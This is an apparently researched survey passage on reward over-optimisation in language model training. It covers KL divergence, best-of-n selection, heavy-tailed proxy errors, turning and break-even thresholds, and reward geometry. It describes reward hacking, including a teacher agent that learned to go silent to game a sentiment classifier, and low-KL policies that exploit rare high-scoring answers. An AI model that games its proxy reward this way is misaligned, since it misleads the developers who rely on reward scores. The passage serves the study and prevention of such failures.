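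The KL penalty set in a training script may differ from the one applied during training. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the penalty as training proceeds to hold KL near a target. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies a worse problem in several open-source programs, which differentiate an estimate of KL and treat the result as the gradient of KL itself. It usually isn't, so training doesn't enforce the intended penalty. Measuring the KL a run reaches is therefore safer than inferring it from the penalty coefficient.

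Training steps are the easiest measure to track, and a developer can use them to stop a single run early. They are a poor way to compare runs, because a step's effect depends on settings such as the learning rate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Sources disagree on whether a penalty does more than slow this movement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement at a given KL and describe the penalty's effect as similar to stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If they are right, a developer who knows a run's KL learns nothing more about the run's true value from the strength of the penalty.

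Model size and general capability describe what a system can do, which is separate from how hard it has been trained towards a proxy. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one performed better at the start and gained less from optimisation, but true value, as their experiment measured it, peaked at almost the same KL for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that using a larger model isn't equivalent to optimising a smaller one harder.

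### The same threshold on different scales

The table gives the thresholds for the three-answer example on several scales. The last column uses the variant in which the bad answer starts with a probability of one in a billion. The rows for KL, bits and proxy reward apply to the exponentially reweighted policy.

| Scale | Turning point | Break-even point | Break-even point, one-in-a-billion variant |
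|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 29 | 121 | 959 |
| e^(−1/λ), the 0-to-1 scale | 0.966 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| KL | 0.60 nats | 1.10 nats | 6.09 nats |
| Average bits, ranked by proxy reward | 1.27 | 2.44 | 9.67 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.619 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| n in best-of-n | 4 | 19 | about 357 million |

The break-even point is at about four times the pressure of the turning point on the λ scale, but the two almost coincide on the 0-to-1 scale. The effect of a safety margin such as "stay at half the break-even point" therefore depends on the scale used. Half the break-even λ of 121 is 60.5, which is well past the turning point, while half the break-even value of 1.10 nats is 0.55 nats, just before it.

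The last column shows how much the result depends on the method. No developer will draw 357 million answers to one prompt, so best-of-n is safe in practice from the one-in-a-billion answer. At n = 1,000, it would return that answer about once in a million prompts. A training method that reweights the whole distribution can reach the same break-even point at λ = 959, because it doesn't have to sample the bad answer first. Real reinforcement learning has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it, so it may fall between the two.

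Reinforcement learning and best-of-n also differ in how much KL they use. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could calculate a "true" score for every policy. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the true score and to over-optimise. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the true or proxy score, and some small, well-aimed changes alter behaviour a lot. A KL limit that suits best-of-n would therefore stop reinforcement learning too early, and one that suits reinforcement learning would let best-of-n over-optimise. Plotting true score against proxy score made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true score.

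Good conversions exist in special cases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a random number of answers, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, and keeping the best. Exponential reweighting achieves the minimum KL for a given average proxy reward, and if proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the proposed policy's KL is within 0.007 nats of that minimum. Under the same assumption, the average number of draws roughly equals λ when both are large, so an average of eleven draws corresponds to λ ≈ 11. This rule fails in the three-answer example, whose rewards are far from uniform. The paper doesn't need a common scale because it defines the turning point on whichever setting the developer adjusts, provided that raising it increases both proxy reward and KL.

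Whether a general claim is true can depend on the scale used to measure optimisation. With break-even standing in for extinction, Kovarik's uniform version failed for the family of goals that differ only in the third answer's lead, because reaching break-even takes an ever larger λ as the lead shrinks. In nats, however, break-even comes at about 1.10 for every lead of 0.02 or less. At that point, whatever the λ, the second answer has vanished and the model gives the third 31 per cent of the time. The uniform version is therefore false for this family if optimisation is measured in λ and true if it is measured in nats. It becomes false in nats too if the family includes goals that wrongly favour ever rarer answers.

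### What KL leaves out

KL divergence compares the probabilities of actions and ignores their consequences. Suppose the base policy presses either of two buttons with equal probability. A policy that always presses the left one diverges from it by 0.69 nats, whether the button changes a font or opens a dam. A model that always writes "large" where it used to choose evenly between "large" and "big" diverges by 14 nats over twenty such choices, though the meaning of its text hardly changes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the states a system visits instead of changes in its actions.

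A small KL is more misleading when the agent takes a long sequence of actions. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base policy. The reward was higher when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum score, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost nothing to the KL. When GPT-3.5 was used to compare transcripts, it rated the base model's as better than the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent.

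The agent used most of its 20-nat budget early, to switch to a different way of behaving, so the average of 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens makes it seem more closely supervised than it was. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average KL per token was lower, but empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total KL, not KL per token.

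They also doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates it. A model trained on human text gives some probability to simple behaviour that no human would show, because it lacks the evidence to rule that behaviour out. They prove that, for an idealised predictor, after a simple but unprecedented event, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the predictor that doesn't grow with the length of the episode. The experiment is small and supports only part of this argument, since silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward.

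KL also doesn't measure abilities that the base policy already has. If a base model can write working malware on request, it does so at a KL of 0 nats. A new prompt can completely change the model's behaviour without changing the policy, because the policy already specifies a response to every prompt. KL restarts from zero whenever a developer uses an optimised model as the base policy for another round of training.

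### Choosing a scale

For a single training run, steps or KL are adequate because the method, proxy and base policy stay fixed. Someone choosing n for best-of-n sampling can use n itself. A comparison between methods should plot true value against proxy reward and also report KL. For an agent that acts over long periods, total KL should be reported with a separate measure of the agent's effects on the world. Yudkowsky's measure suits the broader question of how strongly a system steers outcomes, at least where there are few enough outcomes to list.

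None of these scales can usefully compare optimisation across cases ranging from a language model's training run to human extinction. KL is finite only if the base policy could have taken the same actions, so it has no useful value for a chatbot that a company later connects to laboratory equipment. Yudkowsky's bits apply to any system, but more bits need not mean more harm. In one of his examples, a switch with two settings decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, so setting it takes only one bit. Proving a hard theorem may take hundreds of bits without harming anyone. The number of bits needed for a catastrophe depends on how fragile the world is, as well as on the optimiser.

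Marklund and colleagues come closest to a common scale, because their λ and KL apply to a choice among whole policies. A policy counts as one choice however many actions it involves, which avoids the problem with long sequences. Their scale can be used in a theorem, but nobody can list the policies open to a real agent or say how probable each was before optimisation.

Arguments about extinction usually refer to general capability, and no known formula converts nats into capability. Experiments that raise capability directly can show whether a proxy becomes more harmful as systems improve, but they cannot provide that formula. If the true value of a chatbot's answers starts to fall at 5 nats, we can't use that figure to estimate how capable an agent would have to be before pursuing the same proxy killed everyone.

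## Predicting a turning point from the distribution of errors

No scale of optimisation shows in advance where true value will turn. To predict that, theorists model the proxy's mistakes. They write the proxy reward U of an answer as its true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

An answer can have a high U because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. The shape of the error distribution largely determines which of these explains the highest scores.

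In the three-answer example, the errors are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24, so only the worst answer is overrated. The theory begins with an easier case, in which an answer's error is independent of its true value.

### Independent normal errors

Suppose V and X both follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². An answer of true value v scores u only if its error is exactly u − v. Among answers that score u, the probability density of v is therefore proportional to

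exp(−v²/2σ_V²) × exp(−(u − v)²/2σ_X²)

This is another normal density, so its mean lies at its peak, where v/σ_V² = (u − v)/σ_X². Solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² ÷ (σ_V² + σ_X²)

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true value. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of true value, each extra point brings a tenth of a point. The fraction is always positive, so there is no turning point.

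Exponential reweighting leads to the same conclusion. Under pressure λ, the average true value rises by λσ_V², and the KL divergence is λ²(σ_V² + σ_X²)/2. When both variances equal 1, the gain is the square root of the KL divergence, so it is 1 at 1 nat and 2 at 4 nats.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws, where the chance might fall as 1/x³, are the standard example. The normal and exponential distributions have light tails, though the exponential is the borderline case.

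Tails matter because of what happens at a strict cut-off. Suppose a developer keeps only the answers that score above t. An answer with a true value of 0 passes if its error exceeds t, and an answer with a true value of 1 passes if its error exceeds t − 1. The better answer's advantage is the ratio of the two chances:

P(X > t − 1) ÷ P(X > t)

With standard normal error, this ratio is about 7 at t = 2 and about 15,000 at t = 10. With exponential error, it is the same at every high cut-off. With an error whose tail falls as 1/x³, it is 8 at t = 2, 1.37 at t = 10 and 1.03 at t = 100. In this last case, a good answer is hardly more likely than a bad one to pass a very high cut-off, so passing gives almost no information about quality.

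Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for best-of-n when true value has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. As n grows, the average true value approaches its maximum if the error is normal, levels off below the maximum if the error is exponential, and returns to where it started if the error is heavy-tailed.

The table shows how much these outcomes differ for a model whose answers are half acceptable (V = 1) and half unacceptable (V = 0). Each entry is the share of passing answers that are acceptable. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every column. In the last column it follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls as 1/x³.

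| Share of answers kept | KL in nats | Normal error | Two-sided exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.909 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.860 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | over 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.722 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | over 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.613 |
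| One in a million | 13.8 | over 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.525 |

Only the proxy with power-law error has a turning point, which comes when the developer keeps about the top 26 per cent of answers. All three proxies have the same correlation with true value, 0.71. Under mild selection the proxy with power-law error performs best, so a developer who compared the three by keeping the top half of the answers would choose the one that fails under stronger selection.

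El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same patterns when true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exponential error gives their weak Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless, and power-law error gives the strong version, in which further selection does harm. They also show that the result depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to that of true value. If both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers tends to 1. This could describe a search for rare, enormously valuable outcomes.

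In their numerical results for log-normal error, true value rises, falls, then rises again to a higher level. They caution that the calculation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. The log-normal distribution has a heavy tail, so by the theorem of Gui and colleagues any such recovery must eventually fade.

When error is independent of true value, optimisation can reach a turning point but never a break-even point. A better answer needs a smaller boost from error to reach any given score, so it is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a cut-off. The average true value of the selected answers can therefore fall back to its starting level, as it nearly does in the last column, but not below it. The same holds for best-of-n and exponential reweighting. Any model in which optimisation does net harm must let the error depend on true value.

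### What heavy tails do to a KL limit

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem shows that keeping a model close to its base policy does not always protect against a bad proxy. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

The proof constructs the policy by raising the total probability of all answers scoring above a high reward level t to c/t, where c is a constant. These answers then add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability has grown, and this logarithm is at most −ln P(U > t) when t exceeds c. For a heavy tail, −ln P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, it grows in proportion to t, so the divergence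 doesn't approach zero.

Suppose a proxy reward has a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, for x above 1, and a policy raises the chance of exceeding t to c/t without changing the relative probabilities on either side of t. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the average reward rises by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the same rise requires 0.0003 nats. With c = 1,000 and t = one billion, the average rises by about 1,500 for 0.00005 nats. If the reward followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 15 would require at least 112 nats.

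Almost none of this reward reflects true value. In the last case the new policy differs from the base policy on about one answer in a million, so if true value lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most about a millionth. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that when true value has a light tail, its average cannot rise much while KL is small.

To apply the result to language models, they reweight whole answers according to reward alone, then calculate the probability of each next token from the reweighted answers. This works because a model writes text by appending tokens, with no outside randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

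Their positive result concerns independent errors with light tails. If true value has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty achieves unlimited true value as the penalty shrinks to zero. The shortest argument uses the weights that define the best policy:

exp(λU) = exp(λV) × exp(λX)

Since V and X are independent, the two factors act separately. True value is reweighted by exp(λV), as it would be if the proxy had no error, and its average rises with λ. The argument works only if the average of exp(λX) is finite at every λ. This holds for normal error but not for exponential error, where the average becomes infinite once λ is large enough, so "light-tailed" is slightly too weak a condition.

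A real model has finitely many possible answers, so its error has a maximum and the average of exp(λX) is always finite. If the power-law error in the table is capped at some very large value, a cut-off still has a turning point near the top 26 per cent, but exponential reweighting has none, because the reweighting of V doesn't involve X. Instead, the heavy tail means that nearly all the KL goes into raising the error, so a developer who trains to a fixed KL target gains very little true value.

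The theorem shows that bad low-KL policies exist, but leaves open whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think this depends on how training unfolds, and that proxy reward and KL will more often grow together. But they consider failure likely where developers cap KL or adjust the penalty to hold KL at a target. Once the average reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more than keeping ordinary answers good does.

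A bounded proxy reward removes the problem but sometimes has a drawback. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to take account of enormous losses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalises making rare answers common. They prove that capping this divergence limits the average proxy reward for a family of heavy tails lighter than any power law. They also show that best-of-n is fairly safe from runaway rewards in that family, because the reward grows only as a power of ln n. Both results limit how far the proxy can be inflated, but neither guarantees any true value.

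### Errors that depend on true value

In practice errors are seldom independent of quality. A reward model that likes confident prose makes its largest errors on confident, wrong answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore dropped the assumption. In their first case, true value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At a high cut-off m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

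They assume that true value varies more than the error does, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25 and true value falls from the start. There is still no turning point, because the relation between score and true value is linear under joint normality. The correlation between them is −0.35, which would be visible in an ordinary sample. A proxy can help at first and harm later only if joint normality fails.

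Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case has a turning point. True value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0, the error follows a power law, and the largest errors tend to fall on the worst answers. Average true value then tends to 0 as the cut-off rises. At a given cut-off score, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise is the reverse of the pattern under independence. But a lighter tail also means that fewer answers pass that score, and from their formulas the two effects cancel. Once error dominates the scores, average true value roughly equals the share of answers kept, so keeping the top 1 per cent leaves an average of about 0.01.

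El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can be unbounded. In their construction, true value is never above 0 and averages −1, and worse values are exponentially rarer. The error has an average of zero and the same small variance at every true value, so checking those two statistics would not reveal a problem. But the error's upper tail is slightly thicker for worse options, with exponents running from 4 for the best options towards 3 for the worst. As selection becomes stricter, the highest scores therefore come increasingly from terrible options, and the average true value of the selected options falls without bound.

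The average true value of the selected options falls very slowly. A rough calculation puts their typical true value at about −√(ln m) when the cut-off m is large and measured in units of the error's scale. Bringing the average down to −10 would require selecting more strictly than one option in 10^100. This particular construction therefore poses no practical danger, although the theorem still rules out any general guarantee based on the error's mean and variance.

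Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either if they depend on true value. Gui and colleagues study normally distributed errors whose variance changes with true value. As n grows without limit, best-of-n selects answers at the true value where scores are noisiest. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, selection eventually does worse than the base policy, so it passes a break-even point without any heavy tail. In their simulations, the largest fall in true value from its peak was 1.94, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73.

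Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in a footnote. True value is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the average true value of the answers that pass tends to 0 as the cut-off rises, but the limit is 1, because among the noisy answers those with higher true value are still more likely to pass. The average peaks at about 0.74 when roughly the top third of answers pass, drops to about 0.32 at the top 2 per cent, and then climbs slowly towards 1. A developer who saw the fall would be right to stop, but one who continued might wrongly conclude from the later rise that the danger had passed for good.

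In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), Daniel Russo, who studies decision-making at Columbia Business School, describes a more natural way for volatility to mislead. He analyses a common training method in which developers collect attempts, keep the successful ones, and train the model to imitate them. When outcomes are scores rather than simple successes or failures, developers often count an attempt as a success if its score exceeds a threshold.

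His example has 100 options, or "arms", which the base policy tries equally often. One arm's scores average 0.9 and stay close to that average. The other 99 arms average 0.5, but most of their scores are near 0 or 1. Here V is an arm's average score and X is the luck of a single attempt.

The calculation is simple if all 99 volatile arms have the same distribution, in the middle of the range that Russo uses. The base policy then averages 0.504. At a threshold of 0.84, the special arm succeeds about three times as often as a volatile one, so the special arm's share of choices rises from 1 to 3.1 per cent and the average reaches 0.512. At 0.97, all the arms succeed about equally often and the gain disappears. At 0.99, the special arm rarely reaches the threshold, a volatile arm succeeds four times as often, and the average drops to 0.501. The turning point is therefore near a threshold of 0.84,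 and the break-even point is near 0.97.

Russo also proves a formula that separates the two effects. It gives the ratio of the improvement from training on a threshold to the improvement from training on a success signal that faithfully reflects the average score. This ratio is the product of two factors: how sharply the threshold discriminates between arms, and the correlation, across arms, between the chance of passing and the true average. Raising the threshold at first sharpens the discrimination, and the ratio is about 2.7 at a threshold of 0.84. Beyond 0.97, the correlation is negative.

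The harm in this example is small because a single round of imitation changes the policy only slightly. But all the scores are already between 0 and 1, so capping the reward would not have helped.

### Estimating the tail in advance

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

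Since random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. For the same KL divergence, a developer could keep only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers, which would raise the reward far more. The search did not find the exploits that the theorem describes, which gain a lot of reward for little KL divergence.

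This is decent evidence about the scores but weaker evidence about the errors. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, although heavy tails in V and X could in principle cancel. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The favourable theorem also requires error and true value to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. Gao and colleagues had measured over-optimisation in reward models of this general kind, and Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with the theorem to a lack of independence.

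Later work supports that doubt. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five kinds of task with known correct answers, 65 combinations in all. In six of them, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. A Starling 7B model was among them.

They then tested which measurements could predict where a limit on n would help on fresh data. Accuracy here is the chance that a measurement ranks a case needing a limit above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The correctness of top-scoring answers scored 0.983, and the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers scored 0.972. The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers, scored 0.355. Only nine of the 130 test cases needed a limit, so the difference between the two good predictors is weak evidence that one is better. The failure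 of the score-only measure is a more useful finding, because developers have only the scores when they lack human judgement.

Some methods nevertheless rely on scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail of the proxy reward U for each prompt and uses the estimate to decide how aggressively to select. However, the same distribution of U can arise from very different combinations of V and X. Gui and colleagues could not compare the method directly with their own.

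El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb based on correlation. If the proxy's correlation with true value is ρ, keeping a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the rule allows keeping about the top half of options; with 0.99, the top 14 per cent; and with 0.99995, the top 1 per cent. These figures are a useful warning against being reassured by a correlation of 0.9, but the rule doesn't locate the turning point. In the table above, where the correlation is 0.71, the rule would exclude any selection, but selection helps without limit under normal error and down to the top 26 per cent under power-law error.

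Judging the top-scoring answers directly works better and takes relatively little work. The proxy can score 100,000 answers automatically, and people need only judge the hundred with the highest scores to learn how good the top 0.1 per cent are. A hundred judgements would clearly distinguish an acceptable share of 0.72 in the table from one of over 0.99.

But a sample cannot show that a proxy is reliable for best-of-n when n is larger than the sample, because it may miss rare faults. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in the top share δ of their scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most n × δ times the range of true value. A fault confined to the top one in 10,000 answers therefore changes the result by at most 1 per cent of that range at n = 100, and may only become obvious when n approaches 10,000.

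A mildly heavy tail can go unnoticed in the same way. With a Student t error of 30 degrees of freedom, true value returns to its starting level at a rate of n^(−1/30), a factor that halves only when n reaches about a billion. Gui and colleagues saw only improvement in simulations up to n = 512.

These limits are tolerable for best-of-n, because a developer who plans to draw 100 answers per prompt can test with 10,000. Training is harder to check, because it can make answers common that were too rare to appear in any feasible sample. Maier and colleagues add that a proxy for human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and that the error can grow along any of them. They therefore think the error is unlikely to have a thinner tail than true value in a general-purpose system. That is plausible, but they do not measure such an error, and the tests on reward models showed no clear heavy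 tail.

Deployment can also create new errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users drift towards whatever they have recently seen. The measure used to choose between versions of the system underestimated this drift, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 versions. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The best score any version achieved on the goal was 56,539. Data on users' tastes from before deployment would not have revealed the problem, because the recommendations cause the drift.

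## How the thresholds depend on the goal specification

Error distributions describe an existing proxy, but developers also revise their proxies and need to know how a revision changes the thresholds. In the three-answer example, a tiny revision removes both thresholds.

In that example, Gans makes the proxy reward a weighted average of true value and a spurious feature, with a weight of 0.6 on true value. If this weight is w, the three answers score 0.2 + 0.7w, 0.3 + 0.3w and 1 − 0.6w. The third answer, which is the worst, outscores the first by 0.8 − 1.3w. This lead shrinks as w grows and reaches zero at w = 8/13, or about 0.615. The table gives new calculations for eight weights, with everything else unchanged.

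| Weight on true value | Correlation with true value under the base policy | Turning point (λ) | Break-even point (λ) | Highest true value | True value in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.743 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 0.746 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 0.772 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 14.0 | 28.1 | 0.807 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 28.6 | 121 | 0.862 | 0.4 |
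| 0.61 | 0.89 | 37.6 | 345 | 0.874 | 0.4 |
| 0.615 | 0.90 | 56.9 | 4,834 | 0.880 | 0.4 |
| 0.62 | 0.90 | none | none | approaches 0.9 | 0.9 |

For any weight below about 0.34, optimisation does harm from the start. Between weights of 0.61 and 0.62 the correlation hardly changes, but the true value under unlimited optimisation jumps from 0.4 to 0.9 because a different answer now has the highest score. Under finite optimisation, the true value changes smoothly with the weight. At λ = 200, it is 0.829 for a weight of 0.61 and 0.894 for a weight of 0.62. A developer who never optimises very hard will therefore notice little difference between the two proxies.

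As the third answer's lead shrinks, the break-even point moves out faster than the turning point. The break-even point is inversely proportional to the lead, while the turning point depends roughly on the lead's logarithm. Between weights of 0.61 and 0.615, the lead shrinks 14-fold, so the break-even point moves out 14-fold, but the turning point by only half.

### Rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true-value curve turns. They study reinforcement learning in small environments, where an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. Each policy can be described by how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomise.

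A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A reward function therefore defines a direction, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. Misspecification is the angle between the directions of the true and proxy rewards, measured within the space that the polytope occupies. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

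Optimisation moves the policy's point in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the proxy's direction, so the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face and has to slide along it, and this change of direction can make the true reward fall.

Suppose the face is a horizontal ceiling and the proxy points 20 degrees to the right of straight up. The true reward points 30 degrees to the left of the proxy, which is 10 degrees to the left of straight up. On the way to the ceiling, each unit of movement gains 1 unit of proxy reward and 0.87 of true reward. At the ceiling the point slides right, and each unit of movement gains 0.34 of proxy reward but loses 0.17 of true reward. If the true reward were only 10 degrees to the left of the proxy, it would point 10 degrees to the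 right of straight up, and the slide would gain 0.17 of true reward per unit.

The sign changes when the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. This explains why closer proxies are safer and why the danger grows with optimisation pressure. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases from one stretch of the path to the next, so the path bends further away from the proxy's direction. A misspecification that is harmless at the first face may therefore do damage at a later one.

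To see how common the effect is, the researchers generated grids, grids with a cliff, environments with random transitions, and branching trees. In each run they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 resulting data points. That percentage depends on how the proxies were blended, since those close to the true reward rarely produce the effect, and it is not an estimate of how often proxies written by people fail.

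When the angle between the proxy and the true reward was larger, the true reward peaked earlier and fell further afterwards. But the angle accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop and 12 per cent in the position of the peak. This is unsurprising, because the position of the faces also matters. The number of states had no clear effect on the size of the drop, so larger environments of this kind are not obviously safer.

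### Stopping before any possible loss

If a developer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can use it to decide when to stop training. The cosine of the angle between a training step and the proxy is the proxy gain divided by the product of the distance the policy's point moved and the length of the proxy's direction vector. Some reward within θ of the proxy would fall during the step exactly when this cosine is below sin θ, so training should stop before the first such step.

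In the ceiling example, the cosine is 1 before the ceiling and 0.34 after it. If the developer knows only that the true reward is within 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5 and the rule stops training at the ceiling. If the true reward is known to be within 10 degrees, sin θ is 0.17 and training may continue.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality in the stopping rule. It keeps training while the cosine is at most sin θ, but under the corollary, training should stop once the cosine falls below sin θ. Inside the polytope the cosine is 1, so for any θ below 90 degrees the loop as printed would end before its first step and return the untrained policy. The experiments use the corollary's criterion, so the mistake does not undermine their results.

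In those experiments the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it also gave up possible gains. The average loss ranged from about 10 per cent in environments with random transitions to about 44 per cent in grids with a cliff. Losses varied widely between runs; in random environments the median was about 0.1 per cent, while some runs lost nearly everything. These losses occur because the rule stops as soon as a single candidate for the true reward would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising.

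The rule also depends on the limit θ being correct. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may stop optimisation too late, and in the worst case it gives no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data used to learn the reward.

The angle between proxy and true value can be a poor guide even when it is known exactly. In the three-answer example, a policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three answers. With Gans's weight of 0.6, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, although the correlation between proxy and true value under the base policy is 0.88. The two measures differ because the angle treats all three answers equally, while the base policy produces the third only 2 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.62, the angle is still 81 degrees. If the policy changes by exponential reweighting, a developer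 following the rule then cannot take even the first step, and forgoes the whole rise from 0.743 to 0.9.

A developer can also train for the whole set of possible true rewards from the beginning. Karwowski and colleagues show that the policy with the best worst-case performance maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to tan θ and to the size of the part of the policy's vector perpendicular to the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar approach, training against every proxy that remains sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Neither method offers protection if the true reward lies outside the set considered in training.

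### Goals that leave something out

An angle measures the size of a misspecification but not its cause, which is often omission. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on shared resources, so past a certain point the system can only raise the attributes in its goal by lowering others.

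Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so in the model the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system's stated goal includes only revenue and quality of engagement.

This example applies that model to new numbers. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and the other two attributes at 7. The system uses all the available attention throughout and treats the two attributes in each pair alike.

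| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The turning point comes when all four attributes equal 5, and the break-even point comes when the starting values have swapped places. The goal never changes. At the start, the omitted attributes are plentiful and the system trades them away for a net gain, but after the turning point the same kind of trade produces a net loss.

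Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a system that uses limited resources to pursue a goal that omits some of the attributes people value. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to advance its goal. This isn't necessarily disastrous, since the minimum might be tolerable.

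Their main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. The first is that, for every level of value, however low, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded region. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete goal eventually takes value below any given level. Conversely, if the region is not closed and bounded for some level, a system can pursue some incomplete goal forever while value keeps returning to that level or above.

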